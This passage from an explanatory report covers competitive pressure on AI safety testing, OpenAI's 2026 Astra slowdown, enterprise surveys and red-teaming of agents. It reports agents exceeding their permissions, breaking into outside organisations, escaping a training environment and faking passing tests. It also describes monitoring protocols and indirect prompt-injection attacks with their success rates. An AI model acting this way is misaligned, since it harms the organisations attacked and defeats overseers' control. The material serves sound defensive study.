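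That condition is weaker than it sounds. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attempts at misuse and a careless rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could cut its own figure to 50% and still be the more protective of the two. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. The judgement would be difficult because someone who fails to build a weapon with the rival's model might succeed with a more capable one from OpenAI, so the rival's release doesn't make OpenAI's safeguards redundant. It may also be hard to confirm which safeguards the rival has, since developers publish so little about them.

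OpenAI's safety committee also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are good enough for a release, even when OpenAI has not invoked the clause. A rival's lax release could therefore influence a decision without OpenAI publicly announcing that it had changed its standard.

In its Charter, an older statement of principles reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. AGI means AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. This promise differs from the framework's approach but doesn't contradict it, because the framework deals with careless rivals. However, a company under commercial pressure has an obvious reason to see its rivals as careless.

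The framework was still in use more than a year later. OpenAI (2026) described it in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August the company said it would revise the framework, and in September it applied the existing thresholds to a new model, GPT-6 Astra.

### Why two vendors may both skip testing

Competition can lead two companies to a result that neither wants. In a simple example, two vendors are about to launch refund agents, and each must decide whether to test its product properly or ship it at once. The numbers are profits in millions of dollars.

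| | Vendor B tests | Vendor B ships untested |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor A tests** | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 4, B earns 11 |
| **Vendor A ships untested** | A earns 11, B earns 4 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

If vendor B tests, vendor A earns 11 by shipping and 8 by testing. If B ships, A earns 7 by shipping and 4 by testing. Shipping is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both ship and earn 7, although each would earn 8 if both tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when neither vendor is reckless or mistaken.

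The vendors' profits don't include the losses that fall on retailers and shoppers. Suppose each untested agent causes expected losses of 7 from problems such as false refunds and leaked addresses. The vendor bears 3 of this through compensation and lost contracts, which the table already includes, and retailers and shoppers bear the other 4. If both vendors ship without testing, they earn 14 between them and other people lose 8, for a net gain of 6, compared with 16 if both test.

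If each vendor had to bear all 7, shipping untested would earn it 4 less:

| | Vendor B tests | Vendor B ships untested |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor A tests** | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 4, B earns 7 |
| **Vendor A ships untested** | A earns 7, B earns 4 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

A now does better by testing than by shipping, with 8 against 7 if B tests and 4 against 3 if B ships. Making the vendor bear only part of the extra loss may not be enough. Shipping beats testing by 3 in both columns of the first table, so the vendor has to bear more than 3 of the remaining 4 before testing becomes the better choice, and a vendor that bears 5 of the 7 will still ship.

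Customers could have the same effect by paying more for a tested product. A premium worth more than 3 to the vendor would make testing the better choice, as would a premium of 2 combined with an extra 2 in liability. But customers will pay a premium only if they can tell which product the vendor tested, and they often can't.

The vendors may also behave better if they expect to compete again. Suppose each tests for as long as the other does, and ships untested for ever once the other has cheated. A vendor that cheats gains 3 at once (11 instead of 8) and then loses 1 on every later release (7 instead of 8). If it values each release at a fraction *d* of the one before, cheating does not pay when:

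3 ≤ d + d² + d³ + … = d / (1 − d), which means d ≥ 0.75

A vendor that expects to be in business for years might well meet that condition, but one that is running out of money, or that thinks the next launch will decide the whole market, probably won't. The arrangement also depends on whether each vendor can see if the other tested.

This example uses invented numbers and makes the strong assumptions that the vendors are identical, that they choose at the same time, and that testing removes every loss. Real tests miss some problems, and a vendor that ships first may lose its customers again when the product fails. The large differences between vendors' cheating rates also suggest that competition does not lead every company to behave the same way. The example is most useful for showing what would have to change to make testing worthwhile.

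### The race to build powerful AI first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) studied a more extreme kind of competition in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster, which would harm everyone.

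For example, suppose the leading team has a capability of 3.0 and knows that its only rival has 2.8. If the rival takes no precautions, the leader can stay ahead only by keeping its own safety level below 0.2, which leaves more than an 80% chance of disaster. With a larger lead, it could take more precautions and still win. The less a team minds its rival winning, the less risk it has reason to accept.

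The paper finds that more teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more to winning than skill does. The danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that doesn't know how close the race is has less reason to cut its precautions to the minimum.

The race model fits the business market only loosely. Many companies can sell refund agents at the same time, so a vendor that releases second is at a disadvantage but can still compete. In the model, a disaster hurts everyone, including the team that caused it, whereas a software vendor can leave much of the damage with its customers. A vendor may therefore have less reason to be careful than the racing teams do, but it also has less to gain from releasing a few weeks before its rivals.

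In the race model, knowing a rival's capability makes the outcome worse. Vendors in the repeated version of the two-vendor example keep testing because each can see whether the other tested. Developers that publish many capability scores and few safety results are arguably giving their rivals the less helpful kind of information.

### The slowdown before GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a choice of this kind in the summer of 2026. In July, a group of its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a separate model it had not yet released. A model with Critical capability can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

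The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate at that level. The company acted more gradually. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it expanded its testing, slowed development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

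OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some work on Astra continued under the new controls, while a significant number of tasks remained paused. Whether this satisfied the framework depends on whether the new controls counted as the missing standard for Critical models. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in August 2026 it was still promising the update.

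Monitoring was the most expensive change for which OpenAI gave a figure. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, which is enough for a less careful rival to gain by avoiding the expense.

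Competition may not explain why OpenAI was not running this monitoring system on the model that escaped in July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Haste could have contributed to that mistake, but so could ordinary misjudgement. In either case, requiring monitoring for every model with access to tools would have been safer than guessing which models were dangerous.

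On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. The company published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later and had released the model by 4 September, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. The release came only four weeks after the first warning, but the system card lists outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, so the company had not simply skipped testing to save time.

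OpenAI acted only after its agents had broken into another company, and it still released the model within a month. But it described "great cost and delays" to its research, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources towards safety. It also left its largest training run on hold, which a company that always put speed first would not have done. OpenAI hasn't published how much the delay reduced its sales or set it back against competitors, so outsiders can't judge how large the sacrifice was.

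The two-vendor example suggests one reason for OpenAI's caution. When a developer's own agent breaks into someone else's systems, the developer takes much of the blame and has to repair its own research environment, but when a customer's agent pays a false refund, the customer bears most of the loss. OpenAI therefore has a stronger incentive to prevent the first kind of failure, so its slowdown is not good evidence that developers will take the same care with everyday business products.

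### Proposals for shared limits

A company that slows down alone risks helping a less careful competitor, and OpenAI has used this argument to call for common rules. In July 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led international forum to set safety standards. He said it could guard against "commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI models (Stanciuc, 2026).

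A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out the idea more fully in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence, or AI that surpasses human abilities, may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal also mentions another pause, in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. OpenAI says it then stopped training and testing its most capable models "at a real competitive cost".

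Altman and Brockman also defend competition, which they believe drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. They want companies to keep competing below a shared limit. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this, because a rule that binds everyone would spare it the cost of pausing alone. That isn't a reason to reject the idea, since both companies in the two-vendor example, and their customers, would gain from an agreement to test.

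OpenAI suggests perplexity as the common measure of capability. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts a piece of text, one token at a time:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing at random among four equally likely options. If the probability is one half, the perplexity is 2. Lower scores are better. OpenAI calls the measure its "closest approximation of model IQ".

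Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that doesn't depend on a human marker's opinion. But companies would have to use the same text and adjust for differences in how their models divide it into tokens. They would also need to keep the text secret, or a model might score well because it had seen the passages during training. More fundamentally, predicting text is only part of what makes an agent capable. Later training and a better scaffold can make a model much more effective at using tools without improving its perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone might therefore miss the abilities that worried OpenAI about Astra.

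Perplexity also doesn't measure any aspect of safety. Developers could use it to determine when they need to produce evidence of safeguards, but not whether that evidence is good enough. If *Racing to the Precipice* is right about information, publishing the scores, as OpenAI has already done with its own, could add to the pressure because each company would see how close its rivals were.

*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the proposal, dismisses it as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a fair description of the proposal so far. Constantin points out that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to companies that did not comply. The criticism is too harsh on the principle, however, since a duty to demonstrate safeguards would be a real constraint if enforced.

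Outside groups might be able to check whether companies comply with a joint agreement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November, in which METR, Apollo Research and two other outside groups evaluate OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring. Checking a joint agreement would require similar access to every participating company, including any with something to hide.

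It would also need a penalty, because two vendors who merely promise each other to test still face the payoffs in the first table, where breaking the promise is worth 3. A fine of slightly more than 3 would make testing the better choice if inspectors caught every cheat, but the fine would have to exceed 6 if they caught only half.

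## What business buyers check before they deploy AI

A vendor has more reason to test its product if customers ask for the results and refuse to buy without them. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that more companies now have rules for using AI, but many cannot check whether an AI agent follows them. Buyers also struggle to tell a well-tested product from an untested one, so a vendor that pays for testing may never earn the money back.

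### More companies have policies

The best comparison over time comes from two rounds of a survey by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* covers the earlier round, with more than 750 leaders in 38 countries. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) covers the later round, with about 500 organisations surveyed in December 2025 and January 2026. Stanford HAI labels the rounds 2024 and 2025.

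| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average "responsible AI" maturity, on a four-point scale | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| No responsible-AI policy | 24% | 11% |
| No department mainly responsible for AI governance | 9% | 5% |
| Had an AI incident | 8% | 8% |
| Rated their own response to incidents "excellent" | 28% | 18% |
| Obstacle: gaps in knowledge and training | 51% | 59% |
| Obstacle: budget or resources | 45% | 48% |
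| Obstacle: regulatory uncertainty | 40% | 41% |

On the maturity scale, an organisation at level 2 is still building safety practices into its business, and one at level 3 has all the necessary practices in place, so the average company is well short of a complete programme. In the later round, McKinsey added control of AI agents to the score. Only about 30% of organisations reached level 3 in that area, which probably lowered the average, so the real improvement may be somewhat larger than 0.3.

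The share of businesses without a policy more than halved, which is progress, but having a policy doesn't mean a business tests its AI. A retailer can forbid wrongful refunds in writing without ever checking whether its agent issues them. Companies also seem to have worked harder to prevent wrong answers than to prevent wrong actions. In the later round, 74% of respondents considered inaccuracy a relevant risk and 71% were actively reducing it. For autonomous or unintended actions by AI systems, the figures were 44% and 29%.

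The drop in "excellent" ratings could easily be due to chance. Only organisations that had had an incident rated their response, and the published percentages fit 64 organisations in the earlier round and 38 in the later one, so "excellent" fell from 18 organisations to seven. The share that chose either "excellent" or "good" fell from 67% to 42%, which is harder to explain by chance. Stanford HAI also reports that the share of affected organisations with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, but the number of organisations was 19 in both rounds.

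Lack of knowledge was the most common obstacle to responsible-AI measures in general. When McKinsey asked what stopped companies from using agents at full scale, 62% of respondents chose security and risk concerns, compared with 38% each for technical limitations and regulation. Many buyers are evidently holding back because they are unsure that agents are safe.

### Why other surveys find many more problems

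Other surveys from 2026 give much higher figures for trouble with AI. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on research that the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) did for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* describes who took part.

| | McKinsey and Stanford HAI | EMA |
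|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The two organisations themselves | Cequence Security |
| Sample | About 500 organisations in many industries | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees |
| Use of agents | Not required | All were deploying or evaluating agents |
| What counted | An event in which AI led to harm, such as injury, a breach of legal rights or damage to property | An agent acting outside its intended scope or authorised access |
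| Result | 8% | 65% |

The 65% includes near misses. TechInformed splits it into 29% of respondents who reported a measurable impact on their organisation and 36% who caught the problem before it did material damage. If the refund agent tried to open the payroll folder and the system refused, the attempt could count towards EMA's figure but not McKinsey's.

Both results could come from the same group of companies. For example, 400 of 1,000 companies might use agents. At 260 of those 400, an agent might have gone beyond its scope at least once, and in 80 of these cases someone might have suffered harm. A survey of agent users that counts any overstep would give 65%, and a survey of all 1,000 companies that counts only harm would give 8%. Averaging the two would not give a meaningful rate because they measure different events in different groups.

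The wording can change the answer even within one survey. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations had had agents exceed their intended permissions. Business Wire reports that only 8% of respondents to the same survey said their agents never do so. The two figures don't add up to 100%, presumably because many respondents didn't know or gave some answer in between. Zenity, another company that sells security for agents, sponsored the survey.

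Sponsors like these can get alarming results without falsifying anything, by choosing a broad definition, surveying the companies most exposed to the problem and putting the largest number in the headline. McKinsey also has a commercial interest, because it sells advice on AI, but it defines an incident much more narrowly.

Survey answers also depend on the respondent's job. In McKinsey's later round, whose respondents worked on AI governance, risk or investment, only 5% said no department was mainly responsible for AI governance. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey of 2,050 engineers and IT operations staff for Splunk, a monitoring company owned by Cisco, in which 38% said their organisation had no clearly defined ownership of AI monitoring. Governance and monitoring are different responsibilities, but the engineers may also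 be unaware of someone their head office has appointed.

Surveys are more useful for comparing what the same people believe with what they do. In the EMA research, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, yet only about a third limited each agent to the access its job required. Some 47% had no reliable list of their agents, and 46% could not easily reconstruct everything one agent had done in the previous 30 days. These gaps also make the 65% figure less certain, because a company without a reliable list of its agents will miss some of their mistakes.

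*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. More than half said their AI could act without routine review, but they were managers describing what they believed their own teams were running, and a larger sample would not fix that problem. In the same survey, 87% wanted better ways to approve and control AI, and 87% wanted faster approval. A company might achieve both by approving low-risk uses quickly, but the survey doesn't show how many do.

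### A fall in trust between July and August 2026

VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, asked companies whether they let changes to live systems go ahead based on automated tests alone, without human approval. The share that did, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, while the share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42% (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

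VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) covers the June survey, and Renascence gives the size of the July one.

| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Allow or plan changes on automated tests alone | 66% | 75% | 56% |
| Had an agent or AI feature pass internal tests, then fail a customer | 50% | 49% | 61% |

The August figure of 56% excludes the 16% of respondents whose organisations used no autonomous agents, so it is based on about 118 people. If the same proportion was excluded in July, the 75% figure is based on about 90. With random samples of that size, each figure would have a margin of error of about nine points, and a 19-point fall would be unlikely to happen by chance.

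But the samples were not random. Different readers and panel members chose to answer each month, and more of the August group had the final say over AI purchases. VentureBeat checked whether this explained the fall, but the share also dropped among final decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. The two groups may still have differed in other ways. Reported use of OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely change their software that fast, so the August survey probably reached a different mix of companies.

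The share rose from June to July and then fell, so there is no consistent trend. Comparing August with June is also uncertain, because June's 66% may include companies without agents. If August's figure included them, it would be 47%. Two or three more surveys with the same question and a stable panel would show whether buyers are becoming more cautious.

The last row of the table matters more for assurance. In each month, about half or more of the respondents reported a product that passed the company's own tests and then failed in front of a customer. The August figure covers only companies that test before deployment. In June, the most common complaint about automated tests, from 29% of respondents, was that they matched real results poorly. Keeping a person in charge of approval therefore seems sensible, whether or not more companies are doing so.

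### What testing looks like inside companies

Interviews can show what companies mean by a test, which surveys seldom do. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields that included banking, defence, telecoms and government. They mostly discussed AI that helps build software, though some of the companies also put AI into their products.

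Human review was the standard check. The bank in the study requires a person in the loop for every AI system, and its staff approve the AI's suggestions. This is safe but slow, and several interviewees said AI produces work faster than people can review it. A manager at an aviation software company described the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which somebody has to check all ten answers because nobody knows which two are wrong.

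Companies therefore try to automate some of the checking. A few have one model check another's output. An architect at a telecoms company said that the AI that writes a program should not also write its tests, just as programmers shouldn't be the only testers of their own code. Using a second model helps, but both models can miss the same errors, especially if they come from the same developer. Another interviewee checks whether agents cheat, for instance by writing a test's expected answer into the program so that it passes.

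Some organisations focus less on proving that the model is reliable and more on limiting the damage it can do. A team that runs a national government's digital services never gives the model citizens' raw personal data. About 94% of its staff use AI every day, and the team leader compared the lack of formal policies to the "wild west". Still, the limit on data protects citizens even if a model behaves badly, which a written policy alone would not do.

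Engineers gave an underwater vehicle more autonomy without repeating the full series of controlled tests. In a later trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle, and its emergency cut-off stopped it. The full series should have been repeated because the earlier results did not cover the new level of autonomy.

Testing is hardest where failures must be extremely rare. An architect of driver-assistance systems has a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours, and said the industry lacks the methods to show that AI meets it. Simple statistics explain part of the difficulty. If each trial fails independently with probability *r*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *r*, a tester needs enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

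n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

For the driver-assistance system, this means about 300 million hours of driving without a failure. A retailer that wants fewer than one wrong refund in 100 emails needs about 300 emails handled without a mistake, which staff could check in a few days. For fewer than one in 10,000, it needs 30,000 emails. The calculation also assumes that future emails resemble the test emails, which is not true of emails from a fraudster.

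Bosch and colleagues propose that problems arise when an organisation gives AI more authority than its tests, data controls, containment and human oversight can support. Strong controls around an AI with little authority are wasteful, and the bank comes close to this because its tightly controlled AI can only make suggestions. The researchers present their proposal as a hypothesis for others to test, since 18 interviews cannot establish it. They found many of their interviewees through professional contacts, and they used language models to help summarise the transcripts, though they checked the summaries.

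Many companies deal with the lack of evidence for long unsupervised work by giving agents small jobs. *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025) summarises research led by Melissa Pan on more than 300 teams with agents in live use. The teams named reliability as their greatest challenge, and 68% of the agents ran for fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene. These companies use much less autonomy than the best agents offer, so the missing evidence matters less to them.

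### Why buyers may not reward a tested product

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described a market for used cars where sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers do not. Bad cars can then push good ones out of the market. Something similar could happen with AI agents if vendors know how well they have tested their products and buyers cannot find out.

Suppose a tested refund agent is worth $100 to a retailer and costs the vendor $85 to supply, while an untested one is worth $60 and costs $50. Both are worth selling, but the tested agent creates a gain of $15 and the untested one only $10. If half the agents on sale are tested and the retailer cannot tell which, the most it will pay is the average value:

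0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80

At $80, the vendor of a tested agent loses $5 on every sale and leaves the market. Retailers realise that only untested agents remain, so they will pay at most $60. Sales continue, but each creates a gain of $10 instead of a possible $15. This can happen even when vendors aren't rushing to beat a rival to market.

A higher share of tested agents would help only temporarily. If the share is *q*, the retailer will pay up to 60 + 40*q* dollars, which covers the $85 cost of a tested agent once *q* reaches 62.5%. But at a price of $85, a vendor only breaks even on a tested agent and makes $35 on an untested one. Vendors then have a strong reason to stop testing, which pushes the share back below 62.5%.

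Some evidence suggests that buyers have trouble finding out how safe AI products are. Vendors publish few results from safety tests of their agents, and *The Agentic Reckoning* (2026) reports that 31% of respondents to an earlier VentureBeat survey named vendor opacity as the biggest obstacle to governing AI. Buyers do seem to care about safety. In *The State of Agentic AI & Automation*, a survey of more than 1,500 businesses by the software vendor Jitterbit, 47% ranked security, traceability and guardrails as a top consideration when choosing AI tools. But buyers may still be unable to tell whether a product is safe if its vendor claims to have guardrails without showing how often they work.

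Real buyers can do several things that the buyers in the example cannot. They can try a product first, although in the example a trial is worthwhile only if it costs less than $5, the extra gain from a tested agent. A chain with 500 shops can spread that cost over all of them, but a single shop can't. A trial is also much better at revealing ordinary mistakes than hidden weaknesses. A company could have used Microsoft 365 Copilot for months without discovering that a stranger's email could make the software leak data.

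Most companies also rent AI products and can leave when the contract ends. A vendor might accept a $5 loss in the first year if the retailer then sees how well the agent works and pays $95 in the second. This depends on whether the retailer can judge the agent from experience, which is difficult if failures are rare or if the retailer's own settings may have caused them. Other buyers can learn how well the agent works from its reputation, and faster from public results such as Gray Swan's cheating rates. A certificate could also inform them if it covered the agent's behaviour.

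The example also treats testing as a cost of each sale, but most of that cost is fixed. A $3.5 million test programme adds $35 per customer for a vendor with 100,000 customers, but only $3.50 for one with a million. The larger vendor could supply a tested agent at a cost of $53.50 and make a good profit selling it for $80. Lemons are therefore a greater problem among small vendors, and large ones can't so easily blame the market if they don't test.

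Akerlof's used-car sellers know the quality of their cars, but an AI vendor may not know how its agent will behave with a particular customer's data and permissions. In that case, even if the vendor disclosed everything it knew, somebody would still have to test the agent with that data and those permissions.

A buyer can also make an untested product safer by restricting it. If a $100 cap on refunds raises the value of the untested agent from $60 to $80, the gain from buying it rises from $10 to $30. That is more than the $15 gain from the tested agent without a cap, so the retailer may reasonably buy the untested one. But the cap would not stop the agent from sending one customer's address to another customer.

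## How pre-deployment red-teaming works and what it has found

Companies usually look for faults in an AI agent before release by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make it fail. A retailer might find this way that its refund agent sends one customer's address to another, before any customer discovers it. In public competitions, testers have broken every model they attacked. Some developers' published attack rates fell sharply during 2026, but there is little direct evidence on whether red-teaming prevents incidents after release.

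### Planning a test of the refund agent

The retailer first lists everything the agent can reach. The tools on the product's settings page are not a complete list, because the credentials behind them may allow more, as PocketOS found. The list should also include every place where an outsider can put text that the agent will read. Besides customer emails, the agent may see gift messages, couriers' delivery notes and whatever customers type into the name field of their accounts.

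Next come the forbidden outcomes, in terms that software can check. "The agent must behave safely" gives a tester nothing to measure. For the refund agent, the list might be:

- a refund larger than the order, or a second refund for the same order
- a refund to any card except the one that paid for the order
- a refund above $100 without approval from staff
- one customer's details in an email to another
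- a deleted customer record.

The agent also fails if it turns away customers who deserve a refund. Without that rule, an agent could pass every other test by refusing everyone.

The retailer then decides who or what might cause these outcomes. One tester might play a customer who lies about a broken kettle, another a fraudster who hides an instruction in an attachment, and a third a thief using an employee's stolen account, as at Binance. Accidents deserve as much attention as attacks. If the payment system completes a refund but its confirmation never arrives, an agent that tries again will pay the customer twice.

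### Running the test, fixing faults and deciding on release

Testers need a copy of the retailer's system that behaves like the real one but cannot pay anyone. It might contain invented customers and orders, a mail server that delivers nothing, and a payment service that records requests without moving money. The agent should have the same model version, instructions and limits as it will in live use. If every invented customer has a unique address, software can search the outgoing mail for addresses that appear where they should not.

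The testers should also try to get out of the copy themselves, to check that it is isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes tests in which a Claude model reached the internet and broke into the systems of three organisations. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a safer approach, in which language models simulated the whole environment, so none of the agent's actions were real. But a simulated payment service may never time out as a real one does, so the retailer would do better to run the double-refund test on a copy of its actual software.

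Red-teaming benefits from both human and automated attackers. A person is more likely to think of a new kind of trick, and software can then try thousands of variations on it. The attackers should be free to change their approach after each failure. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, warn that adaptive attacks can easily get past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

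Testers should score an agent on what it does, regardless of what it says. An agent may tell a customer that a refund is impossible after sending one, or promise a refund and never send it. In both cases, testers can check the payment log to see whether the refund was sent.

A hard limit is a stronger fix than an instruction, as the PocketOS deletion showed. For example, a payment service that refunds only the original card will block a refund to a fraudster's card even if the attack completely fools the model.

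The retest needs to be repeated because an attack that worked once doesn't work every time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. If an attack works half the time and the fix did nothing, the attack will still fail a single retest half the time, but it will fail five in a row only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

Retests should also include ordinary emails, because a fix can disrupt legitimate work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Fable scored lower because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks.

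The last step is the release gate, which the retailer should write before seeing any results so that it isn't tempted to adjust the standard to fit them. The gate might require that the agent never leaked an address or sent a payment to a new card in any test, and that its rate of wrong refunds is below 1% with 95% confidence. Someone other than the manager responsible for the launch date should make the decision. The retailer should test the agent again after changing its model, giving it a new tool or raising its refund cap.

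### Who should test what

The retailer can't do all of this alone, and it shouldn't have to repeat work that the developers can do better.

| Organisation | What it should test | What it should pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Resistance to hidden instructions across many tools, and how often attacks succeed when attackers keep trying | Success rates by setting and number of attempts, with and without safeguards |
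| Product developer | The scaffold with its default settings, every model the product may switch to, and the approval prompts | The version it tested, the attacks it tried, the share that worked, and a set of tests that customers can rerun |
| Retailer | Its own refund policy, permissions and limits, and the staff who approve exceptions | Faults it finds, reported to the product developer |

Retailers could easily forget to test the staff who approve refunds. A retailer could slip 20 bad refund requests into the approval queue and count how many staff approve. If they approve eight, human approval is a much weaker safeguard than it seems.

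### What a clean result proves

If a system handles 300 test emails without issuing a wrong refund, the previous section's formula gives 95% confidence that its true failure rate is at most about 1%. A retailer that handles 10,000 emails a day could still issue up to about 100 wrong refunds daily. The true number may be far lower, but 300 emails are too few to show it.

If the agent fails *k* times in *n* tests, the upper bound is the rate *p* at which so few failures would happen only 5% of the time:

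Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* tests out of *n*. For 300 tests, the results are:

| Failures in 300 tests | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Daily failures not ruled out, at 10,000 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 160 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 210 |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% | 350 |

These bounds are valid only if the tests are independent and resemble live use. Three hundred rewordings of ten emails are closer to ten tests than to 300, and emails from a quiet week in February may not resemble those sent during the Christmas rush. Six days after publishing its GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI added a similar warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

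Repeated testing can also produce a clean result by luck. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, and after each failed batch of 300 emails the team makes a change that doesn't lower it. Each batch has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance of at least one clean batch in ten is about 40%. The team can avoid this by reserving a set of emails for the final test.

Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed, as in the earlier example of the fraudster's 300 emails. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Real attempts are rarely independent, though, as results for Claude Opus 4.6 illustrate. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. If further attempts had been independent,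 the chance of at least one success would have passed 79% by the eighth, but it reached only 78.6% after 200. The attacks must have succeeded quickly in some scenarios and never in others. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

A buyer should ask for success rates at several numbers of attempts, because a single-attempt rate is a poor predictor of the others.

A fraudster who finds an email that works can send it again. If it succeeds half the time, another 200 copies would bring in about 100 refunds, worth up to $10,000 if each is capped at $100. So the retailer needs not only a cap on each refund but also a daily limit on total refunds, or an alarm that goes off well before the hundredth.

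### What public competitions have found

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran a contest with the UK AI Security Institute that produced the largest early evidence on attacks against agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated deployments. More than 62,000 attempts led an agent to break its rules, and every model broke its rules in every type of scenario in which it was tested.

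The average success rates differed greatly between direct attacks, which come from the user, and indirect attacks, which are hidden in material such as emails or web pages.

| Rule the agent broke | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Kept information confidential | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Avoided forbidden actions | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Avoided prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Kept to its own objectives | 7.0% | Not tested |
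| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The refund agent is most at risk from the indirect attacks in the second row, which worked almost nine times as often as direct ones. Participants chose their own targets, so part of the difference may reflect which scenarios attracted the most skilled people. Even so, a retailer that tests only direct requests for excessive refunds would miss indirect attacks, the more serious problem.

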